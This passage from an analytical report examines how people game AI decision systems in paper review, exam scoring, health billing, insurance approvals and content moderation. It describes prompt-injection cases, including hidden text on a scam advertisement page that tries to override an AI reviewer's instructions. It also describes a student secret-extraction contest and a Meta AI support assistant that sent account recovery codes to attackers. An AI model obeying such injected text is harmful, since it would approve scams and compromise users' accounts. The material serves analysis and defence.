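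The researchers tried three strategies: keeping the exact meaning of the abstract, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. The AI reviewer rated each paper eight times before the change and eight times after, on a 10-point scale. The researchers counted a success if the average rating rose by a statistically significant amount.

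At least one of the three strategies succeeded on about 38% of papers. In those cases the average rating rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Because three strategies were tried on each paper, up to about 14% of papers could have counted as successes by chance, well below the 38% observed. The strategies worked on more than half of the papers that the AI had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones.

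Not all of this is gaming. An exaggerated abstract misdescribes the paper, but a new one written from a summary might explain it better. The strategy that kept the abstract's meaning is the cleanest test, and it also raised scores, though less often than writing a new abstract did. The gains were larger for soundness and contribution than for presentation, which is odd if only the writing improved, because changing an abstract can't make an experiment sounder.

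The method worked less well on longer papers. In a test on 20 published Nature Communications articles, writing a new abstract succeeded for four papers with Gemini and one with GPT. When the researchers used one model to choose the abstract and another to review it, the method succeeded less often, but when it did, the gains were about as large as usual. An author could therefore still benefit without knowing which chatbot a reviewer uses.

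Rewording spreads differently from a hidden instruction because a reworded abstract is useless to anyone with a different paper. People instead copy the procedure, which produces a different text each time. A conference therefore has no phrase to search for, and a lightly edited abstract looks much like what any careful author would produce with an AI writing tool.

### Do people copy the exploits that work?

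A classroom exercise provides unusually detailed data on copying, though the model in it wasn't judging anything. *The Command Paradox* analyses a November 2025 contest among 785 students on a data science course at IIT Madras in India. Each student wrote two prompts of up to 100 characters, one to make a small language model guard a secret word and one to make it reveal the word. After the deadline, 732 attacks were each tested against 730 defences. Attacks that more than one student had submitted succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for original ones.

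The gap between 7.6% and 3.1% exists because the attacks that students copied were better, on average, than the ones nobody copied. Copying a prompt doesn't make it work any better. Two students submitted an identical attack that asked for either the previous prompt or a story, and it succeeded 33.0% of the time for one and 32.6% for the other. *The Command Paradox* nevertheless presents the gap as students more than doubling their success rate by copying. The data can't show how much the students gained by copying, because that depends on what they would have written otherwise.

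The selection may not have been very skilful either. Only 30 different attacks appeared more than once, and 83 students used them, so a few strong ones could account for much of the gap. If the 7.6% is an average over those students, the pair just mentioned contributes about 0.8 percentage points of it. Some duplicates may not have come from classmates, because the most common one, which nine students submitted, was a well-known attack available online. Students who copied an attack but changed a word may also have counted as original.

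The most successful attack, which broke 60.7% of the defences, seems not to have spread. It appears only once in the list of top attacks, where an exact copy would have had almost the same score and appeared beside it. Three-quarters of the class submitted on the final day, when they had the most opportunity to copy, but late attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for early ones. Before the deadline, students could try an attack on a few defences of their own, but they had no results to show which of their classmates' attacks would win.

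A coaching school has an advantage over a forum if its students report their scores, because it can drop the templates that fail and keep selling the ones that work. Candidates on a forum copy whichever template is most visible, which may be the oldest.

The teacher of the same course had earlier used a language model to grade a programming project, and told students that part of the task was to convince the model of their work's quality. *Hacking LLMs* reports that fewer than 20 students openly tried to influence the grader with text in their code. One of them copied another student's inserted text and repeated it several times for emphasis. Others may have tried in ways the teacher didn't notice. Only a course mark was at stake, so students had less reason to try than someone applying for a residence permit would.

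### How fast exploits spread

Hidden instructions went from a public suggestion to a real paper in about a month. Journalists reported the practice after around eight months, and ICLR published its policy after nine. These are dates of discovery, so the exploit may be older. Nature said only that Lorraine's post may have started the trend.

Change has been slower on the PTE. Pearson introduced its detector 13 years after it began scoring the test by machine, but candidates then changed templates within months of each release. Samant and colleagues removed the dates and percentages from their published graph of detection rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate the speed more exactly. The difference between the two cases is also weak evidence about the effects of sale and copying themselves, because hidden instructions are short and need no practice, whereas a candidate has to memorise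 an essay, book a test and wait for a score.

Counting the cases that someone has detected gives a poor idea of how far an exploit has spread. Nikkei Asia found 17 papers and Nature found 18, but the total could be much larger. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish, and solve it by catching two samples and seeing how many fish are in both. If the two searches were independent and every paper was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

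17 × 18 / number of papers in both lists.

The estimate would be 34 if nine papers were in both lists and 102 if three were. The real overlap isn't public. Even if it were, the estimate would probably be too low, because two searches for similar phrases tend to find the same papers and miss the same ones. Neither search could find instructions in papers submitted to a conference but never posted online.

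The number of flagged candidates can also fall while template use grows. Suppose 1,000 candidates use templates and Pearson's detector catches 58% of them, or 580. A year later 1,500 candidates use templates, but many of the templates are new and the detector catches only 25% of the candidates, or 375. Anyone who looked only at the number flagged would conclude that gaming had fallen by about a third.

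Counts of raw flags can be too high. At ETS, experts confirmed fewer than half of the flagged pairs for two of the three types of comparison, and Auer nearly counted a conference's own trap as an author's misconduct. But once people have checked the flags, the count is usually too low, because nobody checks the cases the software didn't flag.

The undercount is worst for exploits that leave no trace. An abstract reworded to please an AI reviewer looks like any other abstract, and there is no public count of authors who have done this. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found good evidence that authors manipulate AI reviewers and that conferences respond, but much less evidence on what authors do after a ban. It also warns against treating a demonstration that an attack works as evidence that the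 attack is common, and this applies to the abstract experiment too. When conferences banned hidden text, authors may have stopped trying to influence AI reviewers or may have moved to rewording, and a search for hidden text would give the same result either way.

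## Insurance claims: when both sides automate

In US health insurance, hospitals and doctors use AI to write up visits and prepare bills, insurers use AI to check the bills, and each side can adjust quickly to what the other does. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business, and 77% did not disclose this to health providers, according to Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026).

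### One claim, from visit to payment

Suppose a patient sees her usual doctor about back pain. An ambient scribe, software that listens to the conversation and drafts the medical note, records the pain. It also records that they discussed her blood pressure and changed one of her tablets, which a hurried doctor might have left out. Other software reads the note and suggests a billing code. US doctors bill office visits at one of five levels, depending on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. The back pain alone might justify level 3. Adding the blood pressure might justify level 4, which pays, say, $25 more.

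The insurer's software then compares the bill with the diagnosis and with what similar doctors charge. It may pay the bill, reject it, or pay the level 3 price, which is called downcoding. The doctor can accept the decision or appeal and send the full note. If the doctor also orders a scan that needs prior authorization, that request goes through a similar process before the scan takes place.

| Step | What one side can learn about the other | What it can gain |
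|---|---|---|
| Note and suggested code | A software supplier with many hospital clients can see which details tend to support a higher payment | More visits billed at levels 4 and 5 |
| Automated check | The insurer sees which doctors bill higher levels than their peers | Lower payments to those doctors |
| Denial or cheaper code | The doctor sees which claims fail and sometimes why | Codes and wording more likely to pass next time |
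| Appeal | The doctor learns which evidence reverses a decision, and the insurer learns who rarely appeals | Recovered payments for one, uncontested savings for the other |

A software setting that adds $25 to each of 100,000 visits brings in $2.5 million for providers, and an insurer's setting that removes the $25 saves the insurer as much. A doctor is unlikely to spend an hour appealing over $25 on one visit, but both sides handle so many claims that even small quirks in the systems are worth finding.

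Estimates of the extra income from an AI scribe vary widely. Advisory Board (2026) cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, which found that doctors using one brought in roughly $3,000 more a year. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) gives $1,004 a month per provider at one hospital system, or about $12,000 a year, but takes the figure from a report on one vendor's product. Some of the extra income may come from doctors seeing more patients in the time saved rather than from gaming.

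### Evidence that hospitals bill for sicker patients

Coding intensity is the average severity, and therefore the price, of the billing codes that health providers put on their claims. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examines it in Blue Cross and Blue Shield claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. Insurers usually pay a fixed price for a stay, based on the patient's diagnosis, and a further diagnosis on the claim can move the stay into a more expensive category. The researchers called a stay complex if the hospital had coded a complication that could do this.

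The complex share of stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the biggest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. Wennberg and colleagues take this difference as a sign that something unusual is happening in the first group. But they chose that group for its growth, so it would have grown faster than the rest in any case. Some of its hospitals may also have been catching up, since the group started lower, though it ended well above the others.

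The figures on anaemia after childbirth are more informative, because severe cases often need a blood transfusion and transfusions appear in the claims.

| Hospitals | Maternity stays coded with anaemia, 2022 to 2025 | Maternity stays with a transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes grew by more than 30% | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

The transfusion rate rose by half in the first group, though Wennberg and colleagues describe the rate as relatively flat. Even so, the hospitals added about 20 anaemia codes for every extra transfusion. Shawn Stack, a director at HFMA, an association for health-care finance professionals, objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases of anaemia with iron or just monitor them. He is right that a diagnosis of anaemia can be correct even if the patient had no transfusion.

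His objection doesn't deal with the audit, however. At one hospital system, anaemia codes rose from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The local Blue Cross insurer reviewed maternity records there with its own obstetrician, and fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia. The audit is the strongest evidence in the analysis that some codes were wrong. But the insurer had money at stake, and the hospital system was one of the most extreme outliers in the country, so the audit is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

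None of this establishes that AI was the cause. The analysis doesn't record which hospitals used AI, and relies instead on timing, adoption surveys and vendors' press releases. Coding intensity was also rising before these tools were common. Wennberg and colleagues cite federal inspectors who found a sustained shift to more expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019.

### Where the $2.3 billion comes from

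The widely quoted estimate comes from a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* The release adds $663 million of inpatient spending to at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending, and says these sums "may be tied to" more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. HFMA made a stronger claim, reporting that AI coding "drove" the increase. Becker's *BCBS study* makes clear that the amounts are national projections. The published analysis covers only inpatient claims, so it does not support the outpatient figure, which is over 70% of the total. The only amount the analysis ties to a specific code is $22 million, for anaemia in maternity stays.

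The analysis also estimates that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that coding intensity accounts for about a fifth of the rise, or 1.8 percentage points. To estimate the cost of the coding change, the researchers compared actual spending in 2024–2025 with what the insurers would have spent had the mix of complex and simple stays not changed since 2022–2023. This separates coding from price increases, but if patients really were sicker, the extra cost of treating them would also count as coding intensity.

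The association is a federation of insurers and would benefit from lower hospital bills. It also part-owns Blue Health Intelligence, which did the analysis (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

### The study that judged fraud unlikely

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* followed outpatient visits from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. The share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones.

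The analysis had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Adoption sped up only towards the end of the period. In 2021, new national rules also changed how doctors choose the level of a visit. In an earlier Trilliant analysis of physician offices in general, the level 4 code for established patients grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise at the six systems might therefore have happened without AI.

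The study considers fraud unlikely because similar increases at unrelated health systems would have required a conspiracy among doctors or software suppliers. It suggests instead that doctors used to bill too little, partly because they feared prosecution for overbilling. That is plausible, and the conspiracy argument is reasonable against deliberate fraud. It is weaker against gaming, because several hospitals can buy software that looks for billable diagnoses, and their bills can then rise together without anyone conspiring or writing anything false. The study says that vendors have "undoubtedly" promoted their products as a way to maximise payment. According to HFMA, Trilliant advises providers, insurers and drugmakers, so it has clients on both sides.

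### What insurers and hospitals agree on

The Peterson Health Technology Institute brought together hospitals, insurers, developers, investors and federal officials in January 2026, on the condition that nobody would be quoted by name. Its report concludes that AI is raising billing intensity and medical spending. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Advisory Board that all sides accepted in private that AI scribes were increasing coding intensity.

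Agreement between people who usually disagree is some evidence, especially when hospitals concede a point that could cost them money. But the workshop took no measurements, and the participants agreed only that codes had gone up, which is equally consistent with better records and with gaming. Axios reports Pearson's caveat that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, were not yet available. The participants had competing financial interests. On the institute's side, KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) notes that Pearson also heads the Peterson Center on Healthcare, whose mission includes lowering the cost of care.

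### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated. It says that codes show more severe illness because patients are sicker. It attributes this to an ageing population, more chronic disease, and the move of simple cases to outpatient clinics, which leaves the harder ones in hospital. It adds that coding rules have changed and that hospitals are legally required to code correctly.

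As evidence, the association says that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' own codes largely determine that index, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded more aggressively. Longer stays, which the association also mentions, are better evidence. An ageing population also can't easily explain the maternity figures, in which anaemia codes tripled at some hospitals in three years while the rate elsewhere barely changed.

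The association's argument is stronger when it addresses the insurers' own conduct. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run Medicare plans, the government pays an insurer more for sicker members, so the insurer is the claimant. The association cites a 2025 estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that insurers' upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. It says some of the same companies describe their members as sicker when requesting money from the government than when a hospital requests money from them.

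### Telling better records from gaming

The most useful missing fact is the date each clinic turned on its software. Researchers could then compare clinics that started early with similar clinics that started later, and see whether the codes jumped when the software was turned on.

A jump would show that the software mattered, but not how. One test is to look at diagnoses that don't affect payment, which should also become more common if the scribe is simply recording more of each conversation. If only the diagnoses that raise payment increase, someone has probably tuned the system, or trained the people using it, to look for them.

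For anaemia, researchers could look at blood tests. If anaemia codes tripled while average haemoglobin levels stayed the same, the hospital either used to miss cases or now reports cases that don't qualify, and individual patients' results would show which. For office visits, Trilliant points out that scribes create a digital record of each encounter. Clinicians could assign a billing level from that record without knowing which level was billed. An honest system should bill too low about as often as too high. Amol Navathe, a professor of health policy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Digital Health Insights that regulators should start by requiring the collection and reporting of data on these tools.

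Even an accurate code can raise spending for no good reason. Hospitals are paid more for a complicated stay because complications usually take more work. If software finds a mild complication that needed no treatment, the hospital receives the higher price for the same care. Everything on the claim is true, so the problem is in the payment rule. The Peterson report similarly says that more intensive coding would raise costs "even if accurate".

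### Automatic downcoding

Pearson told Advisory Board that insurers can pay the higher bills, move expensive visits to cheaper billing levels, or cut what they pay providers. According to the Peterson report, some already use algorithms that find doctors who bill for unusually many high-level visits and automatically lower the billing codes. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical records, then reverse the decision when the hospital appeals. If so, insurers are judging a particular patient's visit by the doctor's billing pattern, which looks much the same whether the doctor specialises in difficult cases or exaggerates.

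Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators opposed them. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

Participants at the Peterson workshop generally favoured changing prices instead. That would work well enough if AI raised all providers' codes equally. But suppose it raises a city hospital's average bill from $100 to $108, while a rural hospital without it still bills $100. If the insurer then cuts all prices by 7%, the city hospital gets about $100 and the rural one gets $93, even though the rural hospital didn't cause the increase. The report predicts this kind of harm because the providers without these tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

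### When software argues with software

Participants at the workshop described "bot wars", in which automated messages between the two sides multiply. One provider said the review queue kept growing because "Bots don't get tired of asking questions". The Peterson report estimates that each round of a prior-authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. If AI halved the cost of a round but tripled the number of rounds, a request that once took one round and cost $70 would cost $105. The report found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

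Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) quotes Paul Markovich, who runs the parent company of Blue Shield of California, as expecting each company to use AI to "further my self-interest". He also thinks AI will eventually take a lot of administrative cost out of the system. But the consultancy PwC projects that the cost of treating the same patient under an employer's plan will rise by 9% in 2027, the highest rate in 17 years. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes AI coding tools as the fastest-rising cause of the increase.

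Insurers could prevent some disputes by sharing their rules with providers. Optum, a health-services company, reported that a pilot of automated drug approvals with Cleveland Clinic reduced appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. These are the company's own figures, but appeals should fall if the software immediately flags a missing test result, because the doctor can add it instead of appealing a denial later. Under federal rules, many insurers must let providers look up requirements and receive decisions electronically by January 2027.

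The same feedback makes quirks easier to find. The Peterson report describes software that would show a doctor who asks for 18 physiotherapy sessions that the insurer could approve 12 immediately. This saves an honest doctor a week of letters, but a clinic whose patients need eight sessions also learns that it can ask for 12.

### Denials that nobody appeals

Operators can also bias their own decision systems in their favor. An insurer chooses how much evidence its software requires, and it saves money whenever the software rejects a valid claim and nobody objects.

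Patients and providers appealed only 12% of prior-authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, and 82% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF figures in the Peterson report. For every 1,000 denials, that means 120 appeals and about 98 reversals. The 880 denials that no one appeals stand without a second review.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed because the doctor finally sends a missing document, so the 82% isn't the error rate for all denials. The figures also include decisions made without any AI. But if a quarter of the 880 unappealed denials were wrong, 220 mistakes would have gone uncorrected, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected. An insurer could find out how many were wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials, but it has little financial reason to pay for that.

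Appeals are also a poor source of training data for the same reason. If an insurer trains its software on past decisions and treats every unappealed denial as correct, the software will learn to deny the kinds of claims that people don't contest. Making appeals easier would help, and drafting them may be one of the better uses of AI for claimants.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is now testing a program in which reviewers earn money directly from denials. The program, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), began in six states in January 2026. Private technology companies use AI to review requests for certain services that the government considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their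 reviews but gives these companies a share of the savings.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the company for each qualifying denial but not for approvals, according to its *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. The payment is 25% of the service's average regional cost, after a discount for savings from earlier reviews, and is adjusted for quality. (EFF, a digital-rights group, had put the share at up to 20%.) For a service with an average cost of $4,000 and a 10% discount, the company earns $900 before the quality adjustment.

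CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* includes safeguards. It requires a clinician to review every denial, and the agency audits the decisions. The company gets no payment if the provider resubmits the request within 120 days and wins, or later wins an appeal. It gets at most one payment per patient and service, no matter how often the provider resubmits, and it pays for every review.

Whether these rules remove the incentive depends on how many providers give up. Suppose the company wrongly denies a valid request. It gains $900 if the provider gives up, and loses the $50 cost of a further review if the provider resubmits and wins. Wrongful denials would be profitable if more than about one provider in 19 gave up. Audits could change that calculation, but EFF found in records it obtained by suing the agency that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. The agency can also withhold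 payment or remove a company from the pilot, which is probably the more serious threat.

The early results are worrying but hard to interpret. According to EFF, two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The agency wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". A *Washington Post* analysis, as summarised by AASM, an association of sleep doctors, found that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. Services chosen because they are often wasteful should have a lower approval rate. The rise from 62% to 84% is more informative, because it suggests that many of the first refusals were wrong or premature.

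Some of the trouble was disorganisation. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told the agency that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so a claimant there would not have needed an exploit during that time. Hanson notes that the agency's letters to the companies don't establish that patients lost necessary care. Delays are better documented. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be complete in about two weeks.

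The rules that protect providers also make it easier to search for weaknesses. A provider can resubmit as often as it likes, receives a detailed reason for each refusal, and should usually have an answer within three days. Twenty-five attempts would take about 75 days, compared with 17 months if each answer took three weeks. The required clinician review applies to denials, so it may not catch a phrase that gets a weak request approved.

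Providers that submit at least ten requests and win approval for at least 90% of them can skip the reviews for a year or more. A clinic could earn this exemption with ten easy cases and then bill for doubtful ones, although the companies still check some of its claims. The companies have a reason to keep clinics from qualifying, because they earn nothing from an exempt clinic. No public report shows either side acting on these incentives. Congress may end the pilot before anyone finds out whether they do, since the temporary spending law that left it running expires on December 11, 2026.

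### Altered photographs of cars and homes

Claims for damaged cars and homes often rely on photographs, and image software can now add a convincing dent to an undamaged bumper or a water stain to a dry ceiling. If the insurer's AI estimates repair costs from the picture, the owner may get paid for damage that never happened.

Using AI to fake a photograph of a dented bumper is fraud, even if the insurer uses AI to assess it. The photograph misstates a fact and might well fool a human assessor too, and the claimant doesn't need to know anything about how the insurer's model works. An exploit would take advantage of how the model works. Suppose the bumper really is dented, and the owner discovers that the model estimates a higher repair cost when the photograph is taken at dusk. The owner could then get a larger payment with a genuine photograph of real damage. A body shop with hundreds of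 customers could discover this by comparing estimates, much as a coaching school compares test scores.

The two problems need different remedies. An insurer can catch the invented dent by inspecting the car, asking for a live video or checking the original image file. These checks would find nothing wrong with the photograph taken at dusk. To find that quirk, the insurer would have to photograph the same dent in different light and compare the estimates.

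A claimant could also combine the two by faking a picture of a dent and trying several versions until the model gave a high estimate. An insurer that caught the forgery would stop that payment, but the model would still overvalue similar, genuine pictures from other claimants.

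## Content moderation: the trade in takedowns, reinstatements and approvals

People can profit from a social media platform's decisions about other people's content as well as their own. A seller gains when the platform approves their misleading advertisement, and may also gain when it bans a competitor. Some people make a living by arranging bans on behalf of others.

A decision usually goes through four steps. Software flags a post, account or advertisement, or another user reports it. The platform then removes it, or refuses to run it, often without involving a person. The owner can appeal, and the platform makes a final decision. In the European Union, the owner can take that decision to an outside body.

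A scammer cares mostly about getting an advertisement approved, because it may earn enough in two days, before anyone complains. Someone attacking a rival wants a takedown, and may not mind if the platform reverses it a week later. For a creator, the speed of an appeal matters as much as the result. In a 2023 investigation, ProPublica interviewed a Miami model whose Instagram following helped her earn $15,000 to $20,000 a month, so each day offline could cost her $500 or more.

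### Getting a bad advertisement approved

Platforms check advertisements before running them, and the check may include the page an advertisement links to. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a test in which its AI recognised a fake sporting goods shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta says in wider testing this system cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. The company's newer moderation tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A language model that reads an advertiser's page will also read any instructions the advertiser has hidden there.

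In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text in the page's code claimed to replace the AI reviewer's instructions, said that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and repeated the word "APPROVED" many times.

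Unit 42 observed only an attempt, although its heading calls the case a "bypass". It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertisement checker in actual use, and it is unclear whether any AI reviewer ever read this page. The page is therefore good evidence that a scammer thought the trick worth trying, but it doesn't show whether the trick works. In Subramanian's tests, notes to the evaluator rarely changed the verdicts of large models but often changed those of some small ones, so its success would probably depend on which model the platform used.

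The scammer had little to lose by trying. *The Scam Ad Machine*, an investigation by the security software company Gen, found scammers on Meta's platforms running many short-lived advertisements from throwaway accounts. Suppose a scammer submits 100 advertisements, each from a separate $10 account, and each approved advertisement earns $200 after the cost of the ad space. If the platform approves 20, the scammer makes $3,000. If hidden text gets ten more approved, the profit rises to $5,000. The penalty F in the payoff formula is only the $10 it costs to replace an account.

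Most of the methods Gen found are simpler than prompt injection. Some scammers exploit a quirk in the software by putting invisible characters inside a celebrity's name, so people read it normally but a filter looking for that name doesn't find it. Others display a well-known shop's address on a link that leads elsewhere, which is a false statement and deceives people too. These advertisements were running when Gen found them, so they had passed review, but some might have passed without the tricks. Gen also estimates that about a third of the advertisements Meta approved in the UK and EU were scams. Gen sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in a high figure.

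### Getting somebody else banned

In 2021 the news site Motherboard found people selling Instagram bans on underground forums. One seller charged €5 to €30, depending on the account's follower count. Another charged $60 and claimed to have made at least $10,000 in under a month, according to PetaPixel's *Scammers Accept Cash to Get Anyone Banned from Instagram* (2021). At $60 each, making $10,000 would take about 170 bans.

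The seller who charged $60 used what he called an impersonation method. ProPublica describes how another seller, known as OBN, did this. He took a verified account, one that Instagram had marked as authentic, and changed its name, photo and posts to match the target's. He then reported the target for impersonating the verified account.

OBN wrote that he had made about $300,000 from banning and unbanning accounts. In screenshots filed in a lawsuit, he says someone paid him $3,000 to ban a performer with more than 2.8 million followers. She paid him the same amount to restore the account, but he didn't. Meta told ProPublica that OBN had some short-term success in getting accounts removed, but more often took money by falsely claiming he could ban or restore them. Sellers of bans have a reason to exaggerate, so the incomes they report are weak evidence of how often the method worked.

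It is hard to tell whether these reports fooled software or people. Meta used both to evaluate reports, and a copied profile could mislead either. Some of OBN's other methods are easier to classify. He hacked into some accounts and posted offensive material, so a moderator who removed one of them would have judged the post correctly but misidentified its author. He also boasted of bribing Meta's staff, but ProPublica couldn't identify anyone who had taken his money.

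Meta later sued another seller, Idriss Qibaa. Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage* reports Meta's allegation that he submitted false reports and that Instagram disabled the accounts the same day. In some cases it also restored them the same day. The speed suggests that software made at least some of these decisions, though a person could have made them.

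Qibaa said on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts, and that he made over $600,000 a month. If both figures are right, the average customer paid about $3,000 a month. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to pay $200,000 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada, 2025, *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*). He had pleaded guilty to extortion, money laundering, stalking and sending threats, so the conviction doesn't establish how he got accounts banned.

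### Getting an account back

Restoring an account usually costs more than banning one. A dog walker paid a broker about $1,200, according to The Hustle's *Would you pay to get your Instagram account back?*, and a model with 650,000 followers paid a middleman $7,000, according to TechSpot. Owners have a lot to lose, and the seller usually needs a contact inside Meta, which is harder to find than someone to file a false report.

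Meta has an internal account recovery tool called Oops (Online Operations), meant for cases such as public figures, business partners and employees' friends and families. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* summarises a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen workers in a year for misusing their access to accounts. Some had reportedly taken thousands of dollars in bribes. The trade seems to have continued. A 2025 *Globe and Mail* investigation, summarised by Longreads, found brokers who split their fees with Meta insiders. They charged more for accounts with many followers and for those that Meta had disabled for serious reasons, such as sexual content.

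A bribed employee isn't exploiting a quirk in the AI. The employee overrides the verdict, and could do so however accurate the software was.

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant whose tasks included resetting passwords. From about April 17 until early June, attackers asked it to send the code for someone else's Instagram account to their own email address, and it did. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people that attackers had compromised their accounts. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) reports that stolen account names were for sale on dark web markets.

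Meta says that the assistant worked as intended and that a separate piece of code failed to check that the email address belonged to the account's owner. If so, this was an ordinary software bug, and a language model that was harder to persuade might not have prevented it. The remedy is to make the check outside the model, where nothing written in the conversation can affect it.

### Claiming royalties on other people's songs

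YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that rights holders have registered. When it finds a match, the registered owner can collect the advertising revenue. Two men used this system to collect about $23.4 million for more than 50,000 songs they didn't own, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023).

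Their company, MediaMuv, had no direct access to Content ID. TorrentFreak (2021), citing the indictment, reports that it went through an intermediary that YouTube trusted, and that the men sometimes supplied forged documents in which artists appeared to give up their rights. Creator Handbook adds that they hired eight people to search for songs that nobody was collecting money from yet.

This was fraud rather than gaming, because the two men lied about who owned the songs. The matching software relied on that lie, so it could identify every song correctly and still pay the wrong person. The men chose unclaimed songs, so there was often no rival claim to expose them. Each song brought in less than $470 on average over the life of the scheme, too little for most artists to hire a lawyer over, but the men could collect that amount on 50,000 songs.

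According to the indictment, the scheme ran from 2017 to at least April 30, 2021. Creator Handbook says that US tax investigators looked into the company in 2019. If so, the scheme ran for about two years before investigators noticed it and for roughly two more while they gathered evidence. A grand jury indicted the men in November 2021. One received 70 months in prison and the other 46, and the court ordered them to pay artists $3.3 million (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*), about a seventh of what they had taken.

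### How far platforms automate appeals

Sources conflict on whether people or AI decide appeals at Meta. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which users describe automated rejections, and says that Meta planned to have AI handle appeals. A couple who taught English to nearly a million followers lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review.

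Both accounts could be partly true if a person approves what the software recommends, but a user who receives a standard message can't tell whether this happened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools made all five bans the newspaper asked about. The 13% is a relative figure, so it can't be used to work out how often the tools or the staff get a decision wrong. It is also an average, and averages are of little use for measuring gaming.

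### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must tell the user how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires most platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. If the platform used only software to reject the couple's appeal, it would have broken this rule.

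Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, usually at no cost. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage with it in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

The table combines figures from the European Commission with results from two outside bodies, Appeals Centre Europe and the Berlin-based User Rights. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) and Agence Europe report the Commission's figures. Appeals Centre Europe's results come from its *Transparency Report* (2026), and those for User Rights come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues.

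| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | About 30% |
| Outside bodies together | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions where it saw the content | June 2025 to March 2026 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
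| User Rights, cases with a legal review of the substance | 2025 | Not stated | 72.1% |

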